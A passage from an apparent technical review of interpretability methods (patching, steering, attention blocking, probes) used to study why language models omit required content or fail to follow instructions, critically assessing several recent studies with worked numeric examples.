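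In the last row, copying part of the activation has a larger effect than copying all of it, because the partial patch leaves out the second number, which lowers the margin by 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of parts at right angles add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect.

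Their result matters because some methods train the direction to have a large effect. On one benchmark, the best-known of these methods, distributed alignment search, typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to match the effect the network itself produces. A higher score may therefore not mean that the method has isolated the concept more cleanly. They recommend comparing any learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same site.

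*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes another way patching can mislead researchers. A direction may combine two components, one that varies with the input but cannot affect the output and another that could affect the output but is normally dormant. Patching along this direction uses variation in the first component to activate the second, which changes the output through a pathway the model does not normally use. To check for this, researchers can remove the first component and patch again. If the effect remains, the model is more likely to use the direction normally. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers dispute whether dormant pathways explain one of the reported cases.

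Patching part of an activation can also be a better test than patching all of it. In one of Wong and colleagues' tests on the Llama model, patching a direction from a probe that scored each option separately gave a recovery of 0.747 at the line breaks after the options. Patching whole activations gave only 0.178. The researchers suggest that the whole activations brought in content that did not fit the new context. The result also shows that a position may influence the answer through one probe's direction even if another probe's direction has no effect there.

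### Removing or adding a direction

Researchers can also test a direction without a second prompt. To remove it by projection, they subtract the activation's component along w, again scaled to length 1:

h_new = h − (w · h) w

If the model stops following the instruction when researchers set the component of its activations along a direction to zero, that direction was probably necessary. But zero may be an unusual value for that component, and the model may fail because its activations are abnormal. Setting the component to its average over many prompts reduces this risk. If removing the direction changes nothing, the model may hold the same information in another direction, or later layers may recompute it. Researchers can remove a random direction as a control.

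Steering adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength α:

h_new = h + αv

A common choice for v is the average activation on prompts with an instruction minus the average on the same prompts without it. Researchers add v at one or more layers while the model writes, and check whether the model follows the instruction better. They also need to check the rest of the text, because a large α can make the model repeat itself or ignore the task.

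Successful steering shows that adding the vector is enough to change the output, but not that the model failed because it lacked that vector. Steering can improve instruction following, but finding the best place to intervene does not explain how the model follows instructions, as Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patches of Nonlinearity*.

### Attention weights and attention blocking

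A large attention weight on a token in an instruction doesn't show that the token affected the model's output. The weight only multiplies a vector computed from the token, called its value vector. A head may give "Terraform" a large weight and still have little effect if that token's value vector is small or later layers don't use the head's output.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the evidence against treating attention weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing heavily weighted tokens often changed little, while removing low-weight ones sometimes caused severe failures.

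Attention blocking tests more directly whether the model uses a particular span of text, such as the instruction. Researchers choose the span and the later positions to block from attending to it, then set the attention scores from those positions to the span to minus infinity. The softmax turns these scores into weights of zero, and the remaining weights still add up to 1. The researchers then compare the output with that of an unmodified run.

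Information can still get around the block. If the representation of the full stop after an instruction already contains the instruction's content, that content may still reach later tokens unless the block includes the full stop. Blocking also removes everything in the span at once. A sentence such as "Judge the grammar and answer yes or no" specifies both a task and an answer format, and losing either could ruin the score.

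### Splitting an output score into contributions

Direct logit attribution measures how much each component's addition to the residual stream directly raised or lowered a logit. Let u_T and u_D be the vectors that the model uses to score "Terraform" and "Docker", c the vector that a component added to the residual stream, and s the factor by which the model rescales the final sum. The component's contribution to the margin is:

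(u_T − u_D) · c / s

Suppose an attention head contributes 1.5 to the margin, a feed-forward layer contributes −2.0 and everything else contributes 0.3. The margin is then −0.2, so the model scores "Docker" slightly above the required word, even though the head pushed towards that word. This pattern would suggest wrong resolution.

The method measures only direct contributions, so an early head that helps a later head find the keyword may receive no credit, even if the answer depends on the early head. The value of s also depends on every component, so removing one can change the contributions of the others. For omissions, researchers have to decide where in the text the missing word should have appeared.

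The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to an activation from an earlier layer. If "Terraform" scores higher than "Docker" at layer 20 but lower at the end, the layers in between probably reversed the ranking. But middle layers may store information in a form that the final step cannot decode. A model may also represent "include Terraform somewhere" without yet making "Terraform" a likely next word. As with a probe, researchers need an intervention to confirm the logit lens's results.

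### Where does an instruction take effect?

An instruction could change how a model reads a text, or how the model later uses that text to write an answer. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, tested these possibilities on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models answered yes or no to questions about grammar, stereotypes, coherent reasoning, world knowledge and characters' beliefs. The researchers placed the instruction before or after the text, or replaced it with four worked examples.

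Researchers trained linear probes at every layer to predict the correct judgement from activations averaged over either the text or the output. Changing the prompt shifted the probes' accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points for the text and 2.2 points for the output. The output probes' accuracy correlated with the model's own accuracy (Kendall's τ = 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking), while the text probes' accuracy did not (τ = −0.15).

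Part of the 0.62 may reflect whether the model wrote "yes" or "no", because the activation a probe reads at an output token starts from that token's own vector. The probes agreed with the models' answers most often in early layers, which fits this explanation.

The attention-blocking results do not have this problem. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, when the instruction came before the text.

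| What could not read the instruction | Model's accuracy | Probe on the text | Probe on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text only | −4.0 | −0.8 | not stated |
| Everything after the instruction | −58.0 | −0.8 | −3.0 |

The small drop in the top row shows that the models mostly did not need the instruction while reading the text. When the instruction came after the text, and so could not affect how the models read it, average accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 66% when the instruction came first.

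The 58-point drop is harder to interpret. It would leave accuracy at about 8%, far below random yes-or-no guessing, so the models had probably stopped giving either answer in most cases. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have lost the cues about answer format, and treat 58 points as an upper bound on the effect of losing the task information. The experiment also has no condition in which only the output cannot read the instruction. Without it, the results show that the route through the text is mostly unnecessary, but not whether it would be enough on its own.

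The averages also hide differences between tasks. When the text's tokens could not attend to the instruction, accuracy fell by 13 points on grammar but rose by 6 points on questions about characters' beliefs. Processing the text with access to the instruction evidently helps with some tasks and hinders others.

In another test, the researchers reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no". The models' accuracy fell by up to 20.9 points, but the information the probes could read changed little. The models still represented the judgement internally but often failed to express it as the instruction required. The 4-billion-parameter model in Villuri and colleagues' study failed in a similar way when it attached its verdicts to the wrong letters.

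Waldis and colleagues studied single-word answers, so their results may not extend to a résumé, where the model has to follow an instruction hundreds of tokens after it appears. They also used probes to detect the correct judgement, not the instruction.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested whether the activation at a single token carries the instruction. They gave eight simple tasks to OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, using the base version and two later training stages of each. Some tasks, such as giving an adjective's opposite and giving its comparative form, shared the same inputs. The researchers saved the activation at the last token of the instruction, usually a full stop. They then replaced the instruction with a single filler token, patched the saved activation into it and gave the model the input, such as an adjective. If the correct answer became more likely, the saved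 activation must have carried some of the instruction.

Patching improved the rank of the correct answer, but only modestly. The researchers measured the answer's reciprocal rank, which is 1 if it is the most likely next token, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. On the four tasks built from adjectives and animals, the best patches in the 1-billion-parameter models raised the reciprocal rank by an average of 0.04 to 0.17. The models seem to compress part of the instruction into its last token before they see the input, but not enough to make the correct answer the usual first choice.

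A linear probe could identify the instructed task from these activations with over 98% accuracy, even across 200 paraphrases of each instruction. However, the effects of patching them did not always add up. When the base model had to say whether an animal can fly, patching layers 4 and 8 together raised the reciprocal rank by 0.17. Neither layer alone could have raised it by more than about 0.05, because no single layer was among the ten best patches. Methods that test one layer at a time would therefore miss much of the effect, for the same reason that restoring only one of two necessary heads achieves nothing.

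The researchers call this effect superadditive and report that it holds for all models and tasks, but their averages do not support a claim that broad. On a task about implied meanings, patching layers 0 and 1 of the base model raised the correct answer's logit by 0.93 and 0.98 separately, but by only 1.02 together. Their statistical tests also covered only the ten best patches for each task, which favours combinations that work unusually well together. Reciprocal rank is also non-linear. Moving from hundredth place to tenth adds only 0.09, while moving from tenth to first adds 0.9, so two ordinary improvements can look superadditive.

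Bigoulaeva and colleagues then traced how information travels from the instruction to the answer in the 1-billion-parameter models. They replaced each non-linear step with a linear one that matches it for the current input, which let them calculate each path's contribution without intervening on the model. Different tasks used similar attention heads in the early layers and different heads later on. The researchers conclude that instruction representations act as "circuit selectors", determining which later components process the input. This is plausible, but they followed only the connections with the highest attention weights to keep the calculation manageable, and those weights don't reliably show what a model uses.

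The two studies are compatible, because a model could condense an instruction at the instruction's last token and use that summary mainly when it starts to answer. If so, researchers investigating a failed instruction should look closely at the positions where the model writes its output and patch several layers together before concluding that a signal has no effect.

### How reliable are the circuits that researchers find?

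Researchers often combine many interventions to identify a circuit, a small set of components that together produce a behaviour. Finding a circuit for including required keywords would be valuable, but only if the model used much the same components for different keywords and depended on them less for other tasks.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both properties in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used a fast approximation to patching to select the most important 10% of units. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half of its examples. They then set each circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on its own task and on the others.

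| Circuit made of | Median share of an example's circuit covered by the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost when removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole feed-forward layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons in feed-forward layers | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of large components were consistent across examples but not specific to one task. For example, removing the circuit for addition might damage addition badly, but removing another task's circuit would usually damage addition about as much. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward layers. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, but the neurons varied so much between examples that the circuits hardly described the task as a whole.

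Which components were in a circuit also depended more on the discovery method than on the task. When Li and Subramani used a different approximation on the same task, the new circuit of large components had an overlap of only 0.23 with the original, where 1 means identical and 0 means no shared components. Circuits that the original method found for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

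These experiments show why breaking a behaviour by removing some components is weak evidence of a dedicated mechanism. If removing a supposed keyword circuit makes "Terraform" disappear from the résumé, researchers should also check whether the model can still add, and whether removing the circuit for addition makes "Terraform" disappear too. The experiments did not test failed instructions, and Li and Subramani note that their findings apply less directly to methods that change directions in activation space.

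## Can a model's internal state predict, before it answers, whether it will comply?

Patching and steering work best when researchers know where to look, and finding out when a failure becomes predictable can narrow the search. If a probe can predict from the activations at the decision position that "Terraform" will be missing from the résumé, at least part of the cause lies in how the model processed the prompt. If it can't, the model may omit the keyword while writing, or the probe may have missed the signal.

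### Good predictions for new tasks, none for new instructions

Much of the debate starts from *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, a paper by researchers mostly at Apple. They built a simplified version of IFEval with five types of instruction, such as including given keywords, and combined each type with the same 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé. Because every task appears with every instruction type, they could test whether a probe still worked on tasks or instruction types left out of its training.

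Two versions of Llama 2, a Mistral model and Phi-3 mini answered the prompts, and code checked whether each response followed its instruction. The researchers trained linear probes to predict whether a response would pass this check, using activations from before the model had written anything.

| What the probe had not seen in training | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| The task | 0.74 to 0.88 |
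| The type of instruction | 0.50 to 0.56 |

The paper treats the first row as evidence that models carry information about their own compliance before they answer. It calls the probe's direction the "instruction-following dimension" and reports that steering along it improved compliance. The second row is close to chance, so what the probe learned from four types of instruction barely helped it predict compliance on the fifth.

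### What the type of instruction can predict on its own

A probe could produce both rows by detecting only the type of instruction in the prompt, rather than anything about compliance. Suppose a model usually succeeds at including a keyword but usually fails to use a word exactly seven times. The probe would then predict many outcomes correctly from the instruction type alone. It would do just as well on new tasks, because the five types stay the same. On a type absent from its training data, it would give every prompt about the same score, and its AUROC would be about 0.5.

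Probes can easily recognise the type, as Bigoulaeva and colleagues' probe did even across paraphrases.

An invented example can show how high such a probe could score. Five types have 100 prompts each, with success rates of 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, and the probe scores every prompt with the success rate of its type. Each success ranks above all failures from types with lower rates and ties with failures from its own type. Each tie counts as half.

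| Success rate of the type | Successes | Failures | Failures that each success outranks | Pairs won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 205 | 18,450 |
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 190 | 15,200 |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 160 | 9,600 |
| 40% | 40 | 60 | 110 | 4,400 |
| 20% | 20 | 80 | 40 | 800 |

Pairing each of the 290 successes with each of the 210 failures gives 60,900 pairs. The probe scores the success higher in 48,450 of them, so its AUROC is 0.80, which is in the middle of the range the paper reports for unseen tasks.

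The real success rates, listed in the paper's appendix, are just as uneven. Ranking the prompts by these rates alone gives an AUROC of about 0.81, 0.85, 0.79 and 0.91 for the four models, compared with 0.77, 0.83, 0.74 and 0.88 for the probes. For every model, instruction type alone would therefore have predicted compliance slightly better than the probe did. The comparison slightly favours the success rates, because they come from all the tasks while the probes were tested on new ones, but this advantage should be small with 100 tasks per type.

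The probes may still separate successes from failures among prompts with the same type of instruction, but the paper reports no scores within a single type, and the overall AUROC is weak evidence either way. In the invented example, only 8,900 of the 60,900 pairs, or about 15%, compare two prompts of the same type. A probe that ranked all of those pairs correctly and used only the type to rank the rest would raise the AUROC only from 0.80 to 0.87.

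The paper's rephrasing test, which linked the direction to the wording of the prompt, covered 20 prompts with one type of instruction, on two of the models. Because the type never varied, it cannot explain that link. If the link holds up, some failures depend on how a user words a request and not on how difficult the request is. But 20 prompts are too few to establish that, and a probe that responds mainly to surface wording would also show a link to phrasing.

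Even if a probe scored well within one instruction type, that would not be enough to justify the word "know" in the paper's title. A model asked to include a keyword in a résumé may be more likely to leave out "defenestration" than "teamwork", because "defenestration" rarely belongs in one. A probe that detects how unusual the keyword is would therefore predict many omissions, even if the model's activations represented only the keyword and not whether the model will leave it out.

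### Keeping the instruction the same

Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2024) came closer to a within-type test in a companion paper, *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?* They trained probes on finished responses and averaged the AUROC across instruction types. The averages were between 0.61 and 0.72 for responses that models wrote normally, and between 0.51 and 0.58 when the errors were subtle.

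These scores are lower than the 0.74 to 0.88 that probes reached before any response existed, even though a finished response contains far more evidence of compliance than a prompt does. The comparison is rough because the experiments differ in other ways, but the most likely reason is that when a probe ranks responses to the same type of instruction, recognising the type doesn't help it.

*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) avoided this problem by giving every prompt in a test the same format instruction, so a probe could not predict compliance from the type of instruction. The prompts combined questions from three datasets with an instruction to answer in exactly three bullet points or, in a separate test, as a JSON object with given fields. (JSON is a strict text format for structured data.) In the main experiments, linear probes used the activations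 at the last prompt token, taken from layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers used separate validation data to find the lowest confidence level at which at least 90% of a probe's predictions were right. On new prompts, the probe made a prediction only above that level, and otherwise the model wrote its answer without one. This suits an early-warning system, where a few reliable alarms are more useful than a guess about every prompt.

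The probes predicted compliance better for bullet points than for JSON. On JSON, their predictions were right at least 84% of the time, a little below the 90% target. But on two of the datasets they made predictions for as few as 8% of prompts, and on the third they made none. How good 84% is also depends on how often the model got the format right. If it did so 84% of the time, always predicting success would be equally accurate.

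There is some evidence that a model's state before it answers can predict a formatting failure when the instruction never changes, though for the harder format only on a small share of prompts. Because the questions still varied, the probe could be detecting which answers are hard to fit into the format, rather than how the model processed the instruction. For example, a long list of names may not fit into three bullet points.

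Ashok and May also tested where in the prompt predictive information appears. When a probe had to predict the model's eventual answer to a multiple-choice question, activations from the first quarter of the question were nearly useless. Accuracy then rose gradually and jumped at the last few tokens, which supports the usual choice of the decision position. The probes were slightly less accurate when the model went on to write longer answers (correlation about −0.06).

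Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, measured the same kind of confound directly. Agarwal fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, and the prompts never mentioned this constraint. Probes at the last prompt token then predicted, for each of 100 new dishes, which of the five ingredients the recipe would leave out.

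The best probe was right 83.8% of the time. Whether that is impressive depends on the comparison:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always guess the more common outcome over all ingredients | 65.0% |
| Guess the more common outcome for each ingredient | 77.4% |
| Best probe (a small neural network at layer 24) | 83.8% |
| The model's own answer when asked which ingredients it would use | 87.8% |

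The probe scores almost 19 points above the first row, but the name of the ingredient already predicts a lot, much as the type of instruction does in the Apple study. The recipes left out heavy cream 94% of the time and garlic only 19% of the time. The probe's gain over the second row is 6.4 points, and nearly all of it comes from soy sauce and sugar. Probes at layer 8 matched the second row exactly for every ingredient, so they had learned nothing about the individual dishes.

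Even the remaining gain may not reflect compliance because, as Agarwal points out, a probe could simply detect which ingredients belong in a dish. A recipe for a Scandinavian dessert, for example, would leave out soy sauce anyway. The low figure for garlic makes this explanation more likely. After training, Agarwal's compliant models avoided all five ingredients in about 90% of dishes, so a model that leaves out garlic only 19% of the time can't be one of them. The probe was therefore probably reading the activations of a model that did not follow the constraint at all.

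The last row of the table shows that asking the model for its ingredients gave better predictions than any of the eight probes, without using any activations. A probe may therefore add little.

### A near-chance result that the design guaranteed

*How LLMs Follow Instructions* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, April 2026) seems to contradict the idea of early prediction altogether. Rocchetti and Ferrara trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B for nine tasks, including word counts, required and forbidden words, JSON, topic, sentiment and formality. They took activations from the tokens between the prompt and the response, the response itself, and the token that ends it.

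Before the response began, the probes' accuracy was close to chance (50%). It rose sharply once the response started, stayed between 85% and 95%, and peaked at the final token. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models monitor their compliance as they write rather than planning it in advance.

Their data collection rules out the first half of that conclusion. Their appendix explains that the models under study did not write the answers. The researchers gathered a fixed set of responses from four language models and existing text collections, attached them to prompts, and ran each combination through the model once. They created failures by attaching a correct response for one prompt to another prompt. For example, a correct 20-word sentence became a failed answer to a prompt that asked for five words.

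Suppose two examples share a prompt that asks for five words. The one with a five-word response is labelled "success", and the one with a 20-word response is labelled "failure". Later tokens cannot affect earlier activations, so the activations before the response are identical in the two examples. If each prompt has as many failures as successes, no probe on those activations can be more than 50% accurate, even if the model planned every word in advance.

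Their near-chance scores are therefore not evidence against early prediction. To test it, researchers would need to let each model write its own answers, as the Apple group and Ashok and May did.

The higher scores inside the response are more informative. They show that a model's activations reflect whether a given text fits the instruction before it. For sentiment, the same review can fit one prompt and not another, so a probe needs activations that combine the prompt with the text. But the model only read the text and had no influence over it, so the experiment can't show whether the model would use the same information to control its own writing.

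Some of that accuracy may also come from clues in the data. The first few words of a fixed sentence are not enough to tell whether it will end after exactly 12 words. If the probes already score high on length tasks at that point, they must be using something else, such as a tendency for three-word sentences to open differently from long ones. Later in a response, the text itself often shows whether the model has complied. Once a forbidden word has appeared, for example, a program that reads the text can detect the failure as well as a probe can.

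### Is there one signal for compliance?

Rocchetti and Ferrara mainly asked whether models have a general representation of following an instruction, separate from the skills each instruction needs. The flaw in the pre-response comparison does not affect most of their evidence on this question.

They first trained a general probe on all nine tasks together and compared it with specialists trained on one task each. Averaged over layers and positions, the general probe's accuracy was 68% for Gemma, 72% for Llama and 63% for Qwen, while the nine specialists averaged about 75%, 76% and 71%. The gap is modest, and the general probe was more accurate than the topic specialist in all three models. The gap is also hard to interpret, because a probe trained on every task could do well by combining several unrelated signals. Even equal accuracy would not have shown that the tasks share a signal.

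Transfer is a better test, because a probe trained on one task can succeed on another only if the two have something in common. Transfer was mostly weak, with exceptions such as Llama's topic probe, which reached 78% to 87% on the sentiment and forbidden-word tasks.

The researchers also removed the directions that one task's probe used and measured how much worse another task's probe performed. Removing the general probe's directions barely affected most of the task-specific probes. This shows only that one probe can work without the information another uses. The researchers describe it as causal evidence, but they did not check whether the intervention changed any of the model's outputs, so it does not show whether the model itself relies on those directions.

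A further test used ordinary text with no instruction. In Llama, the activations for this text were mostly weak along the probes' directions, as expected if those directions were specific to instructions. In Qwen, the smallest model, they were often stronger than for the instructed tasks, including character counts and JSON, so its probes probably relied partly on general features of language. However, the uninstructed text also lacked chat formatting, which could itself change the activations.

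The Apple group's results, from the other side of the decision position, support the same conclusion. Probes trained on four types of instruction scored 0.50 to 0.56 on the fifth. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) found a similar pattern for whether answers are correct. Several directions predict correctness, each suited to certain kinds of data and task, and many are nearly at right angles to one another. There does not seem to be a single general direction for wrong answers either.

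Researchers have looked for a general compliance signal in several small models, both before and after the response begins. They have not found one that lets a linear probe trained on one kind of instruction detect compliance with another. This fits Bigoulaeva and colleagues' observation that different tasks rely on different attention heads in later layers. Monitoring a model for broken instructions will probably require separate probes for different kinds of instruction.

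The search has not been thorough enough to rule such a signal out. Four types are very few to learn a general concept from. The uneven success rates add to the problem, because a probe trained on them can do well by identifying the type and may miss a weaker signal that all the types share. Researchers could avoid this by training on equal numbers of successes and failures from each type. The type would then not help predict success, so the probe would have to rely on something else.

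### When the model reasons before it answers

Probes have predicted compliance before the answer only in models that answer directly or after a short explanation. Many newer models write long reasoning first, which adds much more computation between the prompt and the outcome. The best evidence on how this affects early prediction comes from mathematics and programming, where success means getting the correct answer rather than following an instruction.

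When a model answers without long reasoning, its success on such problems is fairly predictable. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe at the last prompt token predicted whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests, with an average AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. The researchers had removed from the activations everything that prompt length could predict linearly, so the probe was not just detecting long problems.

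Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, also used a stronger baseline, TF-IDF, which represents each problem by the words it contains and gives less weight to common words. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.64 for TF-IDF and 0.61 for length. The gap was smaller on programming problems, where the best TF-IDF score was 0.86 and the best probe scored 0.91. For one general-purpose model, question length predicted success in mathematics better than the linear probe did (0.73 against 0.68).

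They then varied how much a single model reasoned, using the low, medium and high reasoning settings of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. The model attempted each mathematics problem five times, and the researchers used its activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether its most common answer would be correct. The probe scores below are averages over three sets of problems.

| Reasoning setting | Answers correct | Linear probe (AUROC) | Small neural network (AUROC) | TF-IDF (AUROC) |
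|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The linear probe got steadily worse as the model reasoned more and solved more problems. At the high reasoning setting, a small neural network did much better than the linear probe. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the signal is still there but is harder for a linear probe to detect.

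The numbers at the high setting are too uncertain to support that explanation. One of the three sets is the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. The model solved 93.3% of them at the high setting, which leaves two failures, so a third of the averaged AUROC depends on where the probe ranked those two problems.

A larger test does not support the explanation either. On 2,975 problems from another competition, the researchers predicted how often the model would succeed in five attempts. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, where 1 means the probe ordered the problems perfectly. The linear probe's correlation fell from 0.58 at the low setting to 0.40 at the high one. The neural network's fell from 0.44 to 0.11, so it recovered none of what the linear probe lost.

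The decline looks real, but its cause may have little to do with the form of the signal. The probes use activations from the prompt, before any reasoning takes place, so the reasoning cannot have altered them. The main difference is the outcome the probes have to predict. The correlation for TF-IDF, which does not use activations, also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25. When a model solves nearly everything, its few failures may depend on mistakes during the reasoning, which no method could predict from the prompt.

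The probes' correlation with a difficulty rating based on students' results still stayed at 0.83 or 0.84 at every setting. The model therefore continued to represent something like how hard a problem is for people, but this predicted its own failures less well as it learned to solve hard problems by reasoning at length. A probe that seems to predict failure may be detecting this kind of difficulty. If so, it would become less useful as models improve.

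Early prediction can be useful even if nobody knows what the probe detects. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five combinations of model and reasoning setting, then sent each problem to the combination with the best balance of predicted success and cost. On one set of mathematics problems, this method matched the accuracy of the strongest combination at about 70% lower cost.

When a model reasons before answering, the end of the prompt is no longer where it decides whether to comply. While reasoning about the résumé, the model might list the three keywords, notice that "Terraform" doesn't fit the work history, and decide to leave it out. A probe at the end of the prompt would read the activations before any of this happened, and one placed after the reasoning might predict compliance much better. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not read activations during generation, so they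 could not compare the two positions.

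## Why does required content go missing from an answer?

Even when a probe predicts that a required word will be missing, it may not show why. The cause is easier to trace in database queries than in free text, because a query has a fixed set of fields, such as area or price range, and a program can check whether each required field is there with the right value.

In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) tested eight models with such queries. The models have 7 to 72 billion parameters and come from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2 families. Each model reads a conversation in which a user looks for a hotel, restaurant or attraction, then writes the user's requirements on one line, for example "domain: hotel; area: north; stars: 4". The prompt contains the allowed field names and an instruction to include "only what the user has told you".

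### The fields are readable before the answer, the values mostly are not

The researchers trained linear probes at the decision position to detect which fields were active, meaning the conversation had set a requirement for them. They scored the probes by F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the active fields and raises few false alarms. F1 ranged from 0.752 to 0.808 across the eight models, so a model's activations just before it writes its query indicate fairly well which kinds of requirement apply.

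However, probes usually failed to identify the values at the decision position. In 3,255 test cases, the user had stated a value, such as "north", exactly three turns earlier. A probe on the activations at those words identified the value 96.1% to 99.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% to 31.3% for a probe at the decision position.

The high figures are unsurprising, since the activation at the word "north" starts from that word's own vector. The low figures are more informative about how the models work. A transformer could collect the current values at the decision position, as it does with the fields, but linear probes mostly fail to find them there.

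The values became readable when Dokme and Heck added the field name to the prompt, as in "domain: hotel; area:". A probe at the end of that text identified the value 61.8% to 94.2% of the time. The models seem to retrieve a value only when they are about to write it. Names, times and booking numbers were still hard to read, and the probe identified them 3% to 36% of the time in Qwen2.5 7B.

Interventions confirm that the models depend on the words in which the user stated the value. Blocking all later attention to those words cut the share of correct values from 47–61% to 20–24%, while blocking equally long stretches of text elsewhere changed it by less than one percentage point. Replacing the activations at those words with activations for a different value made the models write the different value in 58–67% of cases, up from 9–12%. The field probes' predictions stayed the same about 98%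 of the time under blocking. A model can therefore represent that the user wants a particular area without retaining which one.

### Sorting omissions into structure, binding and deployment

A required item can go missing because the model never starts the field or because it can't choose its value. To distinguish these cases, Dokme and Heck took two measurements for each required field missing from a query.

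One is p, the probability that the field is active according to the probe at the decision position. The other is a value margin, z. The researchers supply the missing field name and compare how likely the model then finds the correct value and its strongest competitor:

z = log P(correct value) − log P(strongest competitor)

The competitors include values that the user has since changed and likely alternatives from the database. The researchers then apply these rules in order:

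1. If p is 0.30 or lower, the omission is a **structure** case, whatever the margin.
2. If p is between 0.30 and 0.70, or the margin is undefined or too small to trust, the case is **ambiguous**.
3. If p is 0.70 or higher and the margin favours a competitor, it is a **binding** case.
4. If p is 0.70 or higher and the margin does not favour a competitor, it is a **deployment** case.

Suppose a user asks for a cheap four-star guesthouse in the north with parking, and later changes the area to the east. The model writes only "domain: hotel; type: guesthouse", which leaves out four requirements. With invented numbers, the diagnosis might look like this:

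| Missing requirement | p | log P (correct value) | log P (strongest competitor) | z | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| parking: yes | 0.15 | −0.3 | −1.6 | 1.3 | Structure |
| area: east | 0.91 | −2.0 | −0.5 (north) | −1.5 | Binding |
| price range: cheap | 0.88 | −0.2 | −2.4 | 2.2 | Deployment |
| stars: 4 | 0.52 | −0.4 | −1.9 | 1.5 | Ambiguous |

For the area, the model assigns the outdated "north" about 4.5 times the probability of "east" (e^1.5). For parking, it would favour the right value if it wrote the field, but the probe shows no sign that the field is active, and that check comes first in the rules.

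The labels roughly match the three candidate explanations for a failed instruction. Structure cases look like a missing representation, binding cases like a wrong resolution, and deployment cases like an unused representation. The match is loosest for deployment. The probe was trained on annotations to predict which fields the conversation requires, rather than which fields the model will write. If a model tends to end its query after one or two fields, that tendency may have outweighed a good signal for the price range. That would be a wrong resolution, but under the rules it would still count as a deployment case.

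Dokme and Heck applied the rules to seven of the models, in conversations with a simulated user who had one of 500 goals.

| Model | Omissions | Structure | Binding | Deployment | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 687 | 230 | 38 | 197 | 222 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 424 | 149 | 36 | 131 | 108 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 365 | 152 | 28 | 72 | 113 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 780 | 298 | 72 | 89 | 321 |
| Mistral 7B | 173 | 61 | 11 | 19 | 82 |
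| OLMo 2 7B | 314 | 58 | 8 | 173 | 75 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 133 | 55 | 5 | 21 | 52 |

No single cause dominates. Deployment accounts for 55% of the omissions of OLMo 2 7B but only 11% of those of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B. Binding accounts for only 3% to 9% in any model. About a third of all omissions are ambiguous, so the method can't diagnose them. Larger models did not reliably omit less. Llama 3.1 70B left out about one required field for every three queries and the 8B version about one for every eight, but this comparison is rough because each model's queries led to different conversations.

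### Supplying only the field name

If the labels capture real differences between kinds of omission, those kinds should respond differently to the same repair. The researchers kept the query the model had written, added the name of the missing field and let the model continue freely. In the hotel example, they would add "price range:" but not the value "cheap". A repair counted as successful only if the model then wrote the correct value.

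| Label | Qwen2.5 7B: repaired | Llama 3.1 8B: repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 93.4% | 48.6% |
| Structure | 47.8% | 12.5% |
| Binding | 13.2% | 3.6% |
| Ambiguous | 55.4% | 13.3% |

In all six models tested, the repair rate was 36 to 81 percentage points higher for deployment cases than for structure cases. Qwen2.5 7B could fill in the value once the field name was there, so most of its deployment omissions happened because it never started the field.

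Dokme and Heck warn against reading too much into this. They describe the labels as operational diagnostics, not as separate mechanisms inside the model, and point out that the labels and the test both depend on what the model does after it receives the field name. A deployment case is by definition one in which the model, given the field name, does not favour a wrong value, so supplying the field name should usually help. By the same logic, binding cases should usually fail, and they do.

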